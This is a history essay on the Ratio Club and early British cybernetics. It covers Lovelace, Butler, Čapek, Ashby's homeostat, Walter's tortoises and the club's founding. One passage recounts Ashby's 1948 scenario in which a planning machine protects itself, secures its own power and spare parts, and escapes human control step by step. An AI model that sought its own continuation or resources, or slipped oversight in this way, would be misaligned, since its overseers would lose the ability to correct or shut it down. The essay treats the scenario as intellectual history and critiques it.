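# The Ratio Club and British cybernetics: early ideas of machines that exceed their designers

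## The question, the basic concepts, and what had been said before 1945

The Ratio Club was a private dining club in London whose members met to talk about brains and machines. It met regularly from 1949 to 1955 and held one reunion in 1958. Most of its 21 members studied the brain or the nervous system; the others were engineers, mathematicians and physicists. The best known today are the mathematician Alan Turing, the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, the brain-wave researcher Grey Walter, the vision scientist Horace Barlow and the statistician I. J. Good. Husbands and Holland, in *The Ratio Club* (2008), contrast it with a similar, earlier American group that was smaller and more mathematical.

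Several members of the Ratio Club spoke or wrote about machines that would outdo the people who built them. Where that idea first circulated is still an open question. Many discussions of superhuman AI trace it to California, including the debate over what Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres call TESCREAL, a group of ideologies that they say drives the pursuit of advanced AI. If British doctors and engineers were already arguing about such machines around 1950, a history that begins in California begins too late, though it might still be right about other things, such as who later funded the idea and built a movement around it. Judging this requires knowing exactly what people said, which in turn requires a few terms from the period.

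### Cybernetics, feedback and information

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in a 1948 book. He used the word for the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and assumed that the same principles hold in both. For example, a cyberneticist sees the same problem in carrying a full cup of tea across a room and keeping an aircraft level. The person watches the tea and tilts the hand to counter each slop, and the automatic pilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to counter each roll.

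Feedback means using the results of an action to correct the next action. A bather who finds the shower too hot turns the tap a little, waits, feels the water and turns it again. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the error. Positive feedback makes the error grow, as when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Delay can make negative feedback overshoot. If the warm water takes ten seconds to arrive, the bather turns the tap too far each time, and the shower alternates between too hot and too cold.

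Steam engines had long used negative feedback. In a governor, two weights spin with the engine; when it runs too fast, they swing outwards and pull a lever that partly closes the steam valve. John Bates, the neurologist who organised the club, wanted to name it after Humphrey Potter, a boy who according to legend tied cords from the beam of a steam engine to its valves in 1713, so that the engine worked the valves for him. Unlike a governor, Potter's cords did not correct the engine's speed. Husbands and Holland report that many people around 1950 took the central hypothesis of cybernetics to be that the nervous system is a self-correcting device that relies chiefly on negative feedback.

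Information, in the technical sense, is the number of yes-or-no choices needed to pick one possibility from a set. The unit is the bit. Suppose a friend has one of the 64 squares of a chessboard in mind. Asking whether it lies in the left half leaves 32 squares, the next question leaves 16, and after six questions one square remains, so the friend's choice carries six bits. For N equally likely possibilities the number of bits is log₂ N. When some possibilities are likelier than others the average falls, and the American engineer Claude Shannon gave the general formula:

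H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possibility and the sum runs over all of them. A fair coin yields one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten yields about 0.47, because the outcome is seldom news.

Members of the club applied this measure to people. The psychologist W. E. Hick found that the time a person takes to choose rises with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, so going from four options to eight adds about as much delay as going from two to four. But the physicist Donald MacKay argued that a single number could not adequately define information, and he later worked on a version of the measure that took account of meaning and context.

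The members also differed over analogue and digital machines. In an analogue machine, one smoothly varying quantity stands for another, as the height of mercury in a thermometer stands for temperature or a length on a slide rule stands for a number. A digital machine works with separate symbols, such as the beads of an abacus. A slide rule must be about ten times as long to be ten times as precise, while an abacus needs only one more wire of beads. A stored-program digital computer also needs only new instructions to do a new task, whereas an analogue machine usually needs new connections. Turing worked on digital computers, and Walter built small robots with analogue circuits. MacKay, who called himself "an analogue computer man", felt sure that the brain was not a digital computer and doubted that it was an analogue one in the usual sense. A member who doubted that "a machine" could equal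 a brain might therefore have had only one kind of machine in mind.

### Four claims about machines and their makers

The statement that machines will exceed their designers can mean at least four things:

1. A machine can beat its designer at a task.
2. A machine can surpass humans in general.
3. A machine can improve itself or design better machines.
4. A machine can escape human control.

One can accept the first claim and reject the second. A pocket calculator divides faster than the engineer who designed it, but that does not mean it could run a hospital ward.

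A machine that surpassed people at everything would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could probably design a machine better than itself. Denying this requires a further reason, such as that its makers had already reached the limits set by physics, or that each new design depends on years of laboratory trials that more thinking would not shorten.

A machine could improve itself without escaping its owner's control. For example, a draughts program might play better after a night of playing against itself, and its owner could still switch it off.

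The claims also do not build on one another. A lorry whose brakes fail is out of its driver's control but is not intelligent, and a lathe can cut the parts for a more accurate lathe even though it surpasses people only at cutting metal.

### Lovelace's engine

The best-known denial that machines can go beyond their makers dates from 1843. It appears in *Notes by the Translator*, which Ada Lovelace added to her translation of an article by the Italian engineer L. F. Menabrea about the Analytical Engine. Charles Babbage designed this general-purpose calculating machine but never completed it. Punched cards were to control it, as they controlled the patterns woven by the Jacquard loom. Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

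Lovelace's condition is that people know the procedure. They need not know the answer, and she stressed that nobody need have worked a formula through before the engine solved it. She expected the engine to do better than people at such work, which is a narrow form of the first claim. Astronomers had published several calculations of about 295 coefficients describing disturbances in the moon's motion. Fourteen of the coefficients were positive in some calculations and negative in others, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. She allowed that some of the disagreement might come from the observations, but held that the most common source of error in astronomy was faulty calculation, which the engine would remove.

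Lovelace also saw how much a short set of instructions could do. Solving ten equations by eliminating nine unknowns takes 330 rounds of the same three operations (multiply, multiply, subtract), and three cards could direct them all if used repeatedly. Preparing the cards would take little work compared with the work they saved. She thought the engine might even compose elaborate pieces of music of any length, if someone could express the relations between notes in a suitable form. This seems at odds with her remark that the engine originates nothing. One might reasonably ask who originated a piece that even the person who prepared the cards had never heard, but Lovelace did not address that question.

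Lovelace in effect denied that the engine could be generally superior to its designers. She wrote that it had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths", and a machine without that power could hardly use its own judgement to design a better one. She did not discuss machines escaping control, and in her account the cards compel the mechanism to act as it does.

### Butler's machines

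Samuel Butler argued the opposite in print twenty years later, under a pseudonym. He was an Englishman living in New Zealand, where he had read Darwin's *Origin of Species*. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the period's ideas about machines and evolution, describes an anonymous dialogue on Darwin's theory that Butler published in a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, late in 1862. On 13 June 1863 the same paper published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed Cellarius.

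In the letter, Cellarius treats machines as a new kingdom of life. People keep and multiply the machines that serve them best, so usefulness to people plays the role for machines that natural selection plays for animals and plants. Machines have also developed far faster than any animal. Cellarius concludes that if both trends continue, "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race". He predicts that machines will surpass people in power and even in moral self-control, and will hold supremacy over the earth, so he asserts both general superiority and the loss of human control. He expects the machines to treat people well, as domestic animals, because they will need them as stokers, doctors and midwives.

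He wavers over whether machines will make better machines. He notes that machinery already helps to produce machinery, but says at one point that people will always control its reproduction. A few lines later, he says that machines may develop reproductive organs after all, since people have an interest in giving them some. He proposes destroying every machine at once, and argues that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

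Butler recalled in a preface to the revised edition of *Erewhon*, his 1872 novel, that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. Three chapters, beginning with *The Book of the Machines*, present a treatise by an unnamed scholar from an imaginary country that has banned advanced machinery. The scholar argues more closely than Cellarius did. He begins by arguing that consciousness once arose on an earth that had none, so nobody can rule out that it will arise in machines. Later he makes the first claim, noting that calculating engines already do sums faster and more accurately than the best students. Much of the treatise answers objections.

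One objection is that machines cannot reproduce, because people have to make them. The scholar replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the humble-bee, yet no one concludes that clover lacks a reproductive system. People may be to machines what the bee is to clover. A critic might add that no steam engine ever built another steam engine. The answer is that a steam engine resembles a city more than a single animal, because specialised machines make each part and further work joins the parts together. This supports a weak version of the third claim, in which machines take part in producing improved machines but people still design them.

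Another objector says that machines will remain servants, since people scrap any machine that fails to serve. The scholar's reply is the most interesting argument in *The Book of the Machines*, because it doesn't require machines to rebel or even to want anything. Whoever neglects machinery falls behind those who use it, and may be ruined. Each person therefore has a reason to keep improving machines, whatever the result for people as a whole, and "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He reckons that people already depend on machines so much that they would die out within six weeks if stripped of all tools and mechanical knowledge. He fears the speed of change, not any machine of his own day, and he would not trust the later machines he imagines to have a reliable moral sense.

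Some of his countrymen are content with this prospect, because the change would take thousands of years and people could live tolerably under kind masters. A rival author denies that people and machines are separate parties. He regards machines as extra limbs (a spade, for example, lengthens the forearm) and calls a human being a "machinate mammal" whose parts are scattered around the world. On that view machines cannot surpass people, since every advance in machinery is an advance in the human body. He fears instead that machines will shield the weak from competition until the species degenerates. He loses the dispute. After a long argument about whether to spare a laundry mangle settles the cutoff date, the country destroys every invention of the previous 271 years.

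It is unclear how much of this Butler believed. In a preface to the second edition of *Erewhon or Over the Range* he denied that the machine chapters were meant to ridicule Darwin, and he called their reasoning a "specious misuse of analogy". It is safer to say that he stated the claims, and several of the replies to them, than that he predicted anything. He did notice self-regulation, which the cyberneticists would later study. Both Cellarius and the scholar single it out as the machines' counterpart to intellect, and the scholar gives the governor of the steam engine as an example. Neither explains how much a regulator can achieve, or how to find a better one without a person to design it.

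### Čapek's robots

The Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote his play about artificial workers in 1920, and it opened in Prague early in 1921 and in New York in 1922. His robots are made of artificial living matter, and a factory sells them by the thousand. In the English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), the factory's manager, Domin, who has an interest in selling robots, tells a visitor that they are mechanically more perfect than people and have "an enormously developed intelligence, but they have no soul". The engineer who designed them had removed whatever did not help with work, such as happiness and playing the piano. Domin thus claims that robots surpass people at useful work, but not in other respects.

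The robots kill all of humanity but one, so the play contains the fourth claim in its most extreme form. The revolt starts because a scientist, at the visitor's wish, has secretly altered the formula to make some robots more human, not because the robots are intelligent. A few hundred altered robots are enough to lead the rest, who already outnumber people and serve as soldiers. The robots also fail to improve themselves. They cannot make more robots because the formula is lost, and the one man they have spared, a builder, cannot recover it. Life can continue only through two humanised robots, a couple like Adam and Eve. The writer thus imagined a total loss of control to machines that could not reproduce, let alone design better successors.

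George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* in London in 1924, according to a Seton Hill University guide to the play. Čapek replied that he had been much more interested in men than in robots.

Each of the four claims had appeared in print in some form decades before the club met. So neither the club nor anyone in late twentieth-century California can have originated the bare idea that machines might outstrip people. The remaining question is who first argued for it from an account of how actual machines work, with a device or a theorem that others could check.

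### What survives of the club's discussions

The club's discussions of that narrower question are hard to reconstruct because nobody kept detailed records of its meetings. The Macy conferences, the American cybernetics meetings of 1946 to 1953, published transcripts of their later sessions within a year or so. Husbands and Holland point out that the Ratio Club could influence the world only through its members' effect on one another and on one another's work.

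The two historians reconstructed a list of 38 meetings from notices in Bates's papers, members' own records and a list that Bates drew up in the mid-1980s. These sources disagree in places, and a few meetings may be missing. The evidence for what people said comes from letters, Ashby's private journal and a notebook that the engineer John Westcott kept from 1949 to 1953. Correspondence mentions a tape recording of a session in Cambridge in May 1952, but the tape has not been found. The historians also interviewed surviving members about half a century after the events. Half of them remembered pronouncing the club's name as the English word "ratio" and half as the Latin "rat-ee-oh", so their memories of what was argued may also be unreliable. In *The origins of British cybernetics*, the same historians call the club poorly documented and its significance hard to establish from published sources.

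Sources disagree about how many members the club had and when it stopped meeting regularly. Wellcome Collection's catalogue entry for *The Ratio Club*, a single box of papers dated 1949 to 1985, gives a maximum of fifteen members and January 1956 as the end of regular meetings. Husbands and Holland count 21 members and put the last regular meeting in September 1955. Their membership figure is better, because the catalogue's list of people has nineteen names, counting Bates, and lacks only the psychiatrist Eliot Slater and the physicist Victor Little.

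Historians disagree about how much the club mattered. Husbands and Holland consider it the most powerful and influential cybernetics group in Britain. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *A serendipity of mavericks* (2024), Williams calls it the most visible part of British cybernetics, but not the whole of it or the most significant part. If Williams is right, the club's silence on a subject would be weak evidence that people elsewhere in Britain were silent on it too.

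The gaps in the record make it easy to attribute too much to the dinners. In December 1952 MacKay gave the club a talk called "Perils of Self-awareness in Machines". The title doesn't make clear whether the machines were to endanger people or self-awareness was to cause trouble for the machines. There is better evidence for Turing's talk of December 1950, "Educating a Digital Computer", because he had published a paper on the same topics that year. But the paper is direct evidence only of what he wrote for its readers. Historians have to piece together what he told the club, and how the others answered him, from letters and recollections.

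## From wartime research to the homeostat and the tortoises, 1943 to 1951

### Radar, gunnery and code-breaking

Most of the club's future members worked in medicine or on secret technical projects during the Second World War. Britain did little biological research for the war effort, so many biologists learned some electronics and joined the engineers working on radar and communications. Husbands and Holland name nine future members who worked on radar. One of them, the zoologist John Pringle, ran all of Britain's airborne radar development for a time, when he was barely thirty. Hick and Bates studied how gunners follow a moving target by eye, and Turing and Good broke codes at Bletchley Park.

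This work gave people from different fields the same problems. A radar receiver picks up a faint echo mixed with random electrical noise, so someone has to judge whether a blip is an aircraft. A biologist who had spent years on that problem could see the eye as another receiver and ask how the brain separates signal from noise. Gunnery added the problems of prediction and feedback. A shell takes several seconds to reach an aircraft, so the gun must point to where the aircraft will be, and each miss helps correct the next shot. MacKay worked on artificial sense organs for aiming naval guns, and he later traced his interest in the brain to that time. The code-breakers had early computing machines, which led some of them to wonder whether people could build an artificial brain.

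Bates claimed in a 1952 draft article that Wiener's ideas had been common knowledge among biologists who met engineers during the war. He was probably right about feedback, since Ashby had published on its role in the nervous system in 1940, three years before Wiener and his colleagues. The claim is weaker for the mathematics of signals and noise, because some of it had reached British researchers through Wiener's technical reports. Husbands and Holland (2012) write that British cybernetics at first developed largely independently of American cybernetics.

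### Craik's small-scale models

Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist at Cambridge, spent the war studying how people operate artillery machinery. His only book, *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), describes the nervous system as "a calculating machine capable of modelling or paralleling external events". Craik considered prediction one of the most fundamental properties of thought and argued that it takes three steps. A person translates something in the world into symbols, works from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into the world. An engineer does this on paper when calculating whether a bridge will stand. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor did it with pulleys that looked nothing like the sea but combined several regular motions as the tides do, so it could give the height of the water months ahead.

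Craik suggested that nerve cells form small-scale models of this kind. An organism with such a model could try several actions on it, discard the bad ones and carry out only the best. For example, a person who imagines the ice on a pond giving way can learn that walking on it is dangerous without falling in.

Craik believed human thought was more flexible than that of any machine, but he saw no reason in principle why people could not build a device that recognised and remembered things. He did not go as far as any of the four claims about machines and their makers, because he argued only that machines could match certain human abilities. But his argument removed one reason to deny those claims. If prediction is a mechanical process, a bigger or faster mechanism might predict better than the person who built it.

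Craik died at 31 in a traffic accident while cycling through Cambridge on the last day of the war in Europe. In his notes for the club's first meeting four years later, Bates wrote "No Craik" and underlined it three times. Someone at that meeting proposed naming the club after Craik. Wiener and the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch both quoted him with approval, and Walter said that wartime conversations with him had inspired the tortoises.

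Ashby wrote to Craik in 1944, after reading the book. He thought "model" too vague and proposed the mathematical term isomorphism. Two systems are isomorphic if each element of one pairs with exactly one element of the other, and the operations match as well. A slide rule works because of an isomorphism. It pairs each number with a length, its logarithm, so that adding lengths corresponds to multiplying numbers:

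log(a × b) = log a + log b

Ashby predicted that isomorphism would matter as much in psychology as velocity does in physics. Craik sent a three-page reply, and further letters showed that they agreed on much about what science can describe.

In the same letter, Ashby responded to Craik's suggestion that a brain with randomly connected nerve cells might become orderly through experience. Ashby replied that he had worked on this idea for years and had established that it was true, provided that "orderly" meant organised so that the behaviour preserves the organism. Craik's thinker rejects a bad action after testing it on a model, whereas Ashby's organism has no model and must get into trouble before it changes.

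### Turing's advice to Ashby

By late 1946 Ashby was planning a machine to demonstrate the idea. Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, dates its first appearance in his private journal to 19 November. Turing wrote to him that month. Turing was then designing a digital computer called the ACE (Automatic Computing Engine) at the National Physical Laboratory near London. Turing (1946) advised Ashby to "do your experiments on the ACE, instead of building a special machine". He reasoned that a general-purpose computer can model any other machine if given suitable instructions. He also told Ashby he was more interested in modelling the brain than in practical computing. The catalogue entry for the laboratory's file, the Science Museum Group's *A.C.E. Miscellaneous*, describes the letter as revealing what Turing really wanted to do with the ACE.

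Ashby built the special machine despite the advice, which was sound in principle but of little use to him at the time because the ACE did not exist. According to the timeline in the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, Turing's group wrote programs for the unbuilt computer in 1946, and the laboratory's director halted work on a test version in 1947.

### How the homeostat worked

Ashby wanted to explain how an animal comes to have the right feedback. The designer of a radar-controlled gun makes sure that its feedback is negative, since positive feedback would drive its aim away from the aircraft. Insects, whose behaviour is mostly inborn, get the right feedback through natural selection. But a kitten has to acquire most of its feedback by experience, and it may shrink from a saucer of milk and then run towards a fire.

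The difficulty is that no nerve cell's action is right or wrong in itself. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) gives the example of an engine driver who pulls the throttle one way for a green signal and the other way for a red one. If the driver crosses to the other side of the cab, the arm movement that used to close the throttle opens it. The driver soon adjusts, even though the nerve cells have no information about signals or trains.

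Ashby's answer was ultrastability, the ability of a system to regain stability by changing its own internal settings when a vital quantity leaves its limits. He called such quantities essential variables; body temperature is one. When an essential variable goes outside its limits, the settings change at random until it returns, and then they stay fixed. Asaro points out in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that Ashby at first called this trial and error a "functional circuit" and only later recognised it as feedback. An ultrastable system thus has ordinary feedback, which corrects small disturbances, and a second kind, which changes the settings when the first fails.

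Ashby built the homeostat's four identical units from military surplus parts. Each had a magnet on a pivot, and the aim was to keep all four magnets near the centre. A wire attached to the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage it picked up depended on the magnet's position. This voltage controlled the current the unit sent to the other three. Four coils surrounded each magnet, three carrying currents from the other units and the fourth carrying the unit's own current. When one magnet moved, it therefore moved the others, and their movements in turn affected the first.

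In simplified form, the magnets obey this rule:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here xᵢ is how far magnet i lies from the centre, and aᵢⱼ is the strength and direction of unit j's push on magnet i. A single magnet acting only on itself returns to the centre if a is negative and moves further away if a is positive. With several magnets, stability depends on all the values of aᵢⱼ together.

Each unit had a uniselector, a rotary switch common in telephone exchanges, that could set these numbers. The switch had 25 positions, and Ashby took their values from a published table of random numbers. When the current from a unit passed a fixed limit, a relay closed and moved that unit's uniselector to its next position. The four uniselectors together had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations of positions.

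Two units and round numbers are enough to illustrate a run. Unit A stands for the environment, and the operator fixes its settings by hand. Unit B stands for the nervous system and has a uniselector. Each magnet pushes itself back towards the centre with strength −1, and B pushes A with strength 2. Only A's push on B can change.

1. The uniselector starts at a position where this push is 2. Someone moves both magnets one degree to the right. Each pulls itself back with strength 1 but receives a push of 2 from the other, so both move further out. The current from B passes its limit, the relay closes and the uniselector moves on.
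2. The next position gives a push of 1. The magnets still move outwards, though more slowly, and the relay closes again.
3. The third position gives −2. Now B's magnet moves against A's. Both swing to and fro in smaller and smaller arcs until they rest at the centre. The relay stays open, so the uniselector stays where it is. A further nudge dies away without any switching.
4. The operator reverses the current from B to A, so that its push is −2. The setting that worked a moment ago now drives the magnets outwards, and the uniselector starts moving again. If it comes round to its first position, the magnets settle, although that setting failed before.

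In the real machine, two units could represent the environment and two the nervous system, which gave the nervous system 625 combinations. Ashby's colleagues tried to disrupt it in ways he had not planned for. They turned a magnet round, put bars across the troughs so that the magnets could swing only to one side, and joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. He reported that the homeostat reached a new stable combination every time. It could do this without detecting what they had done, because only a current beyond the limit triggered a change.

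The machine also had a serious fault, which Ashby admitted. It had to abandon its old adaptation to make a new one, as if a child could learn two times three only by forgetting two times two. In 1948 he called this a minor difficulty that more units and small changes would solve. He spent several chapters on it in *Design for a Brain*, arguing that besides ultrastability, a brain needs parts that stay unchanged for long stretches while others adapt.

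The homeostat is better dated to 1948 than to 1947, the year Asaro gives, because the index of *Volume 11 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (Ashby, 1948) has the entry "Homeostat works" among his notes on getting the machine to run. Ashby demonstrated it on 1 May 1948 at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, where Walter worked. Wiener later called the idea of ultrastability "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day" (quoted in Haug).

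Ashby then wrote to Turing again, probably early in 1949. The Archives Hub summary of the letter gives no date, but Ashby mentions Wiener's 1948 book and a coming meeting on control mechanisms on 7 May. He reported that he had built his machine, the homeostat, and he accepted Turing's point that a digital computer such as the ACE could imitate it. Turing replied that he had not yet read Wiener and was not sure he could come to the meeting.

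### Hick's doubt

In 1947, before the machine worked, Hick had questioned the principle behind it. He told Ashby that he was "not entirely happy" with the conclusion that a long enough series of random changes must end in stability. Ashby admitted that he had no rigorous proof, but he had little doubt that the conclusion was true "in a rough and ready, practical way". He had claimed more in a letter to Craik three years earlier, where he wrote that he had recently achieved full mathematical rigour. The two statements are consistent if he meant in 1944 that he had stated the principle exactly, not that he had proved that the search always succeeds.

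A little probability shows what a proof would need. Suppose that a fraction p of all settings is stable and that each change picks a setting at random, independently of the last. The chance that n changes all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If one setting in a hundred is stable, the chance of failing 500 times in a row is less than 1%. For any p above zero, the chance of failure approaches zero as the changes continue. But Hick's doubt remains if no setting is stable. In the run above, A and B settle at first only if the push from A to B is below ½. If all 25 positions gave larger values, the uniselector would turn for ever. An animal might also die before it reached a good setting, and we can't tell from the formula whether a large brain would find one in a reasonable time.

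Husbands and Holland regard the homeostat as an existence proof, showing that such a mechanism can work but not that it must. By 1952 Ashby was describing the changes more generally, as ones that could be random but did not have to be.

### Walter's tortoises

Walter's machines explored a room with only two artificial nerve cells, each a radio valve with its relay. He built the first two machines, Elmer and Elsie, in 1948 and 1949, and described them to the club in December 1949. Each had three wheels and a shell, hence the name "tortoise". A light sensor turned with the front wheel, so it always faced the way the wheel was pointing. The shell hung loosely and closed an electrical contact when it bumped into something.

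These few parts produced several kinds of behaviour. In the dark, the front wheel kept turning as it drove, so the tortoise wandered in loops while its sensor scanned the room. A moderate light stopped the turning, and the tortoise headed roughly towards it. A very bright light started the turning again and sent the tortoise away. When the shell touched an obstacle, the tortoise ignored the light, and its circuit switched rapidly between pushing and turning until it got past. The same circuit also led the tortoise to recharge, without extra instructions. Walter put a bright lamp in a hutch with a battery charger. A tortoise with a full battery turned away at the entrance, but as its battery ran down the circuit became less sensitive, the lamp no longer repelled it, and it went in.

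Walter described the results in "An Imitation of Life" in *Scientific American* in May 1950. He was interested in how much behaviour two elements could produce when connected in several ways, and concluded that the richness of a brain's connections might matter more than the number of its cells. He also placed a tortoise between two equal lights, a version of the old puzzle about a donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay. The scanning sensor always met one light before the other, so the tortoise went to that one first and usually visited the other later.

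Walter drew his boldest inference from how the tortoises behaved in front of a mirror. Each tortoise had a small lamp on its head that went out whenever its sensor picked up enough light. At a mirror, the sensor picked up the lamp's reflection and the lamp went out. With the reflection gone, the lamp came on again, and the cycle repeated, making the tortoise flicker and jig. Walter compared it to a clumsy Narcissus, and wrote that in an animal such behaviour might count as evidence of some degree of self-awareness.

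The simpler conclusion is that the behaviour is poor evidence of self-awareness, in animals as well as machines. A lamp and a light sensor explain the whole dance, and the circuit contains no representation of the tortoise. Walter recalled in his 1953 book *The Living Brain* that he had fitted the lamp only to show when the steering motor was running, and that the mirror dance was an accident. The accident bears on Lovelace's view that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do, because Walter knew every part of his machine and still had not foreseen what it would do. But a machine can surprise its designer without outperforming him, and the tortoises did nothing better than Walter could have done it himself.

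In 1951 he described a further circuit that could learn by association. After enough pairings of a whistle with another stimulus, the whistle alone produced the response. He did not predict in either article that such machines would take over, though Ashby had already gone much further in his predictions.

### What Ashby told the public

In the 1940s Ashby set out to interest the public in his ideas, and according to Haug he pasted the resulting newspaper cuttings into his journal. Popular magazines and radio programmes presented the homeostat as an artificial brain, and *Time* covered it in January 1949. But Ashby did not enjoy attention. When *Design for a Brain* was in press, he wrote in a private notebook that he had no liking for "this sort of success".

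Ashby made his own case in *Electronic Engineering*, a British trade journal, in December 1948. The list of his publications at ashby.info gives the title as "Design for a Brain", which he used again for the book. The American magazine *Radio-Electronics* reprinted the article in March 1949 as "The Electronic Brain". Its editors evidently changed some words, since the reprint has "tubes" where a British writer would put "valves".

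After describing the homeostat, Ashby asks how much of a machine's performance comes from its designer. He compares two imaginary chess players. One, which he calls a "slave-brain", is a computer like the ACE that follows its designer's rules for judging positions. It may analyse very well, but he argues that its strategy can be only as good as the designer's, and that its thousandth game will be no better than its first. The other is a perfected homeostat that receives a signal only when it makes an illegal move or when a game ends in mate. It starts with random moves and plays terribly, but gradually drops whatever leads to defeat. Since its improvement does not depend on the designer's knowledge of chess, it could eventually play better than the designer. Ashby writes that a synthetic brain "should eventually beat its own designer" and that this prospect "is now in view".

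This is the first of the four claims, and Ashby supports it with a mechanism and a working device, which Butler and Čapek did not have. But the device had only learned to keep four magnets near the centre, and getting from there to chess would take much more than the "minor developments" he expected. His account of the slave-brain also has problems. A computer that applies its designer's rules might well beat the designer by looking several moves further ahead. And if the ACE could imitate the homeostat, as Ashby soon told Turing, then a computer could also learn from its defeats, so his two players differ in how they get their rules rather than in whether they are digital.

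The article then describes a machine of the distant future that could handle situations too complex for any human brain. It might take in tables of statistics and volumes of scientific facts, and issue a vast set of instructions for solving the world's political and economic problems. The instructions would seem "rather meaningless to those who had to obey them", but they would work because the machine used principles that people had not yet discovered.

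Ashby sees at least two dangers. The designer must set many details arbitrarily, such as the valve voltage, and each choice gives the machine a temperament. One machine might respond to every problem with immediate violent activity, while another might keep collecting information as long as any doubt remained. Any machine that works in its own way must have a temperament, and this one's would be too complex for its designer to understand.

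Ashby considers selfishness the more serious danger. A machine of the homeostat type judges an action by how the feedback affects it, not by whether the action benefits people. Its makers would train it heavily to serve them, but if it really developed its own powers it would be "bound eventually to recover from this". He then describes how people might lose control of a machine that plans the economy. Its orders begin to give more weight to the supply of power and the price of valves, which affect it directly. Once the world depends on its planning, people accept its reasonable suggestion to bury it deep underground for safety, and they agree to lock its power switches in the "on" position. The machine plans the national budget, and more and more of the money goes towards its own development. Among so many directives, hardly anyone notices that automatic factories now deliver valves straight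 to its repair equipment, that it has its own atomic power supply, or that it has decided it no longer needs its human attendants.

The article ends with an artificial brain directing the social order, which Ashby presents as a danger. He asks how this will end and suggests that the simplest way to find out is "to make the thing and see". It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this.

Ashby makes the fourth claim plainly. He also makes a version of the second, since he expects this type of machine to "develop beyond us". He comes close to the third when he describes the machine planning its own enlargement, but he does not describe it designing a better successor. As in Butler's *Erewhon*, people lose control without a revolt, through a series of steps that each seem sensible. Ashby adds a reason why the machine would take part in these steps.

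That reason depends on an assumption about the machine's essential variables. Ashby treats a brain as a means to its own survival, so his machine protects itself. But he chose which quantity the homeostat kept within limits, and another designer might choose one that measured human welfare. This would weaken the charge of selfishness, but the machine would still need power and spare parts to do its job, and could have reason to secure them. Ashby also does not explain why the machine's training must wear off. The homeostat gave up a setting only when the setting stopped working, so a machine whose makers kept correcting it might stay trained as long as they could affect it.

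Ashby published all this nine months before the Ratio Club first met, so the club cannot have been the source of the idea. Radio Science (1949), a Sydney magazine, printed the article in June and called it "highly controversial". At the top, it quoted Ashby as announcing a machine that could play beyond the level "of its master", but the phrase in the article itself is "of the man who designed it".

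## Inside the Ratio Club, 1949 to 1958

### Bates's rules

Bates had the idea for the club at a symposium on animal behaviour in Cambridge in July 1949. On 27 July he wrote to Walter that people interested in cybernetics needed somewhere to discuss it freely. He proposed a small dining club whose members would eat a simple meal and then turn their chairs towards a blackboard, where someone would open a discussion without much preparation. The meal would cost five shillings, not counting drinks. Bates had thirteen people in mind, including himself. Husbands and Holland describe most of them as his friends and associates.

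Bates wanted only people who "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". John Westcott, an engineer, met this condition only because he had just spent a year in Wiener's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bates also wanted to balance physiologists and psychologists who knew some electronics with engineers interested in biology. Everyone he invited accepted.

A second rule barred professors, because junior scientists might hesitate to contradict them. Members who became professors were supposed to resign. Ashby, who had just turned 46, noted in his journal that the club was for young people and joked that his "chronically juvenile appearance" must have got him in. Three years later he tried to bend the rule by proposing J. Z. Young, who headed the anatomy department at University College London. D. A. Sholl, an anatomist in Young's department, protested to Bates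 that he valued the club because nobody there had to be on guard and academic status did not matter. According to Powell and Harper's *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of John A. V. Bates* (1995), the members considered admitting professors at their meeting on 19 June 1952. They kept the ban, and Young came only as a guest.

In a letter to Bates on 1 September 1949, MacKay suggested calling the group the Babbage Club, the Leibniz Club, the Beta Club (after a symbol in feedback theory) or the MR Club. MR stood for *machina ratiocinatrix*, Latin for "reasoning machine", a phrase from the introduction to Wiener's book. After the first meeting Albert Uttley, who worked on radar and early computers, proposed the root word *ratio*, meaning computation or the faculty that calculates, plans and reasons. The club's name therefore came indirectly from Wiener's introduction, although members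 were supposed not to have needed his book.

### McCulloch, Turing and Good

Bates timed the first meeting so that Warren McCulloch, who was coming to London for a medical conference, could speak at it. The club met in a basement room of the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in Queen Square. All seventeen members came except Walter, whose wife had just had a baby, which he described to Bates as "a male homeostat". McCulloch gave a popular talk from 1946, "Finality and Form in Nervous Activity", and judging by their letters, almost all the members were disappointed. Bates, who had by then heard him speak six times, complained that McCulloch had "chunks of his purple stuff stored parrot-wise". But he still thought McCulloch worth hearing, and the club asked him back in 1953.

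McCulloch had been more provocative at the conference, as Husbands and Holland (2012) report in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*. He said he had shown that machines can have ideas and purposes, and that designing one that knew its own thinking would therefore not be hard. He was answering Frederick Golla, the director of the Burden Neurological Institute, who held that living beings could "objectify themselves" and no mechanical thing ever could. Both men were discussing whether machines could match people in one respect, and neither said that machines would surpass them. The same article dates the club's first meeting to 13 September, but 14 September is more likely, because Ashby wrote in his journal on the 20th that it had taken place six days earlier.

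The zoologist John Pringle suggested adding a mathematician to keep the biologists in order and stop the discussion becoming too vague. At the end of the first meeting, he and the physicist Thomas Gold proposed Turing, and everyone agreed. Turing replied on 9 October that he was "honoured" but "unlikely to be able to attend many meetings", since he lived in Manchester. The Wellcome Library's *Alan Turing and the Ratio Club* (2012) quotes the letter. The mathematician Philip Woodward and the physiologist William Rushton joined at about the same time as Turing.

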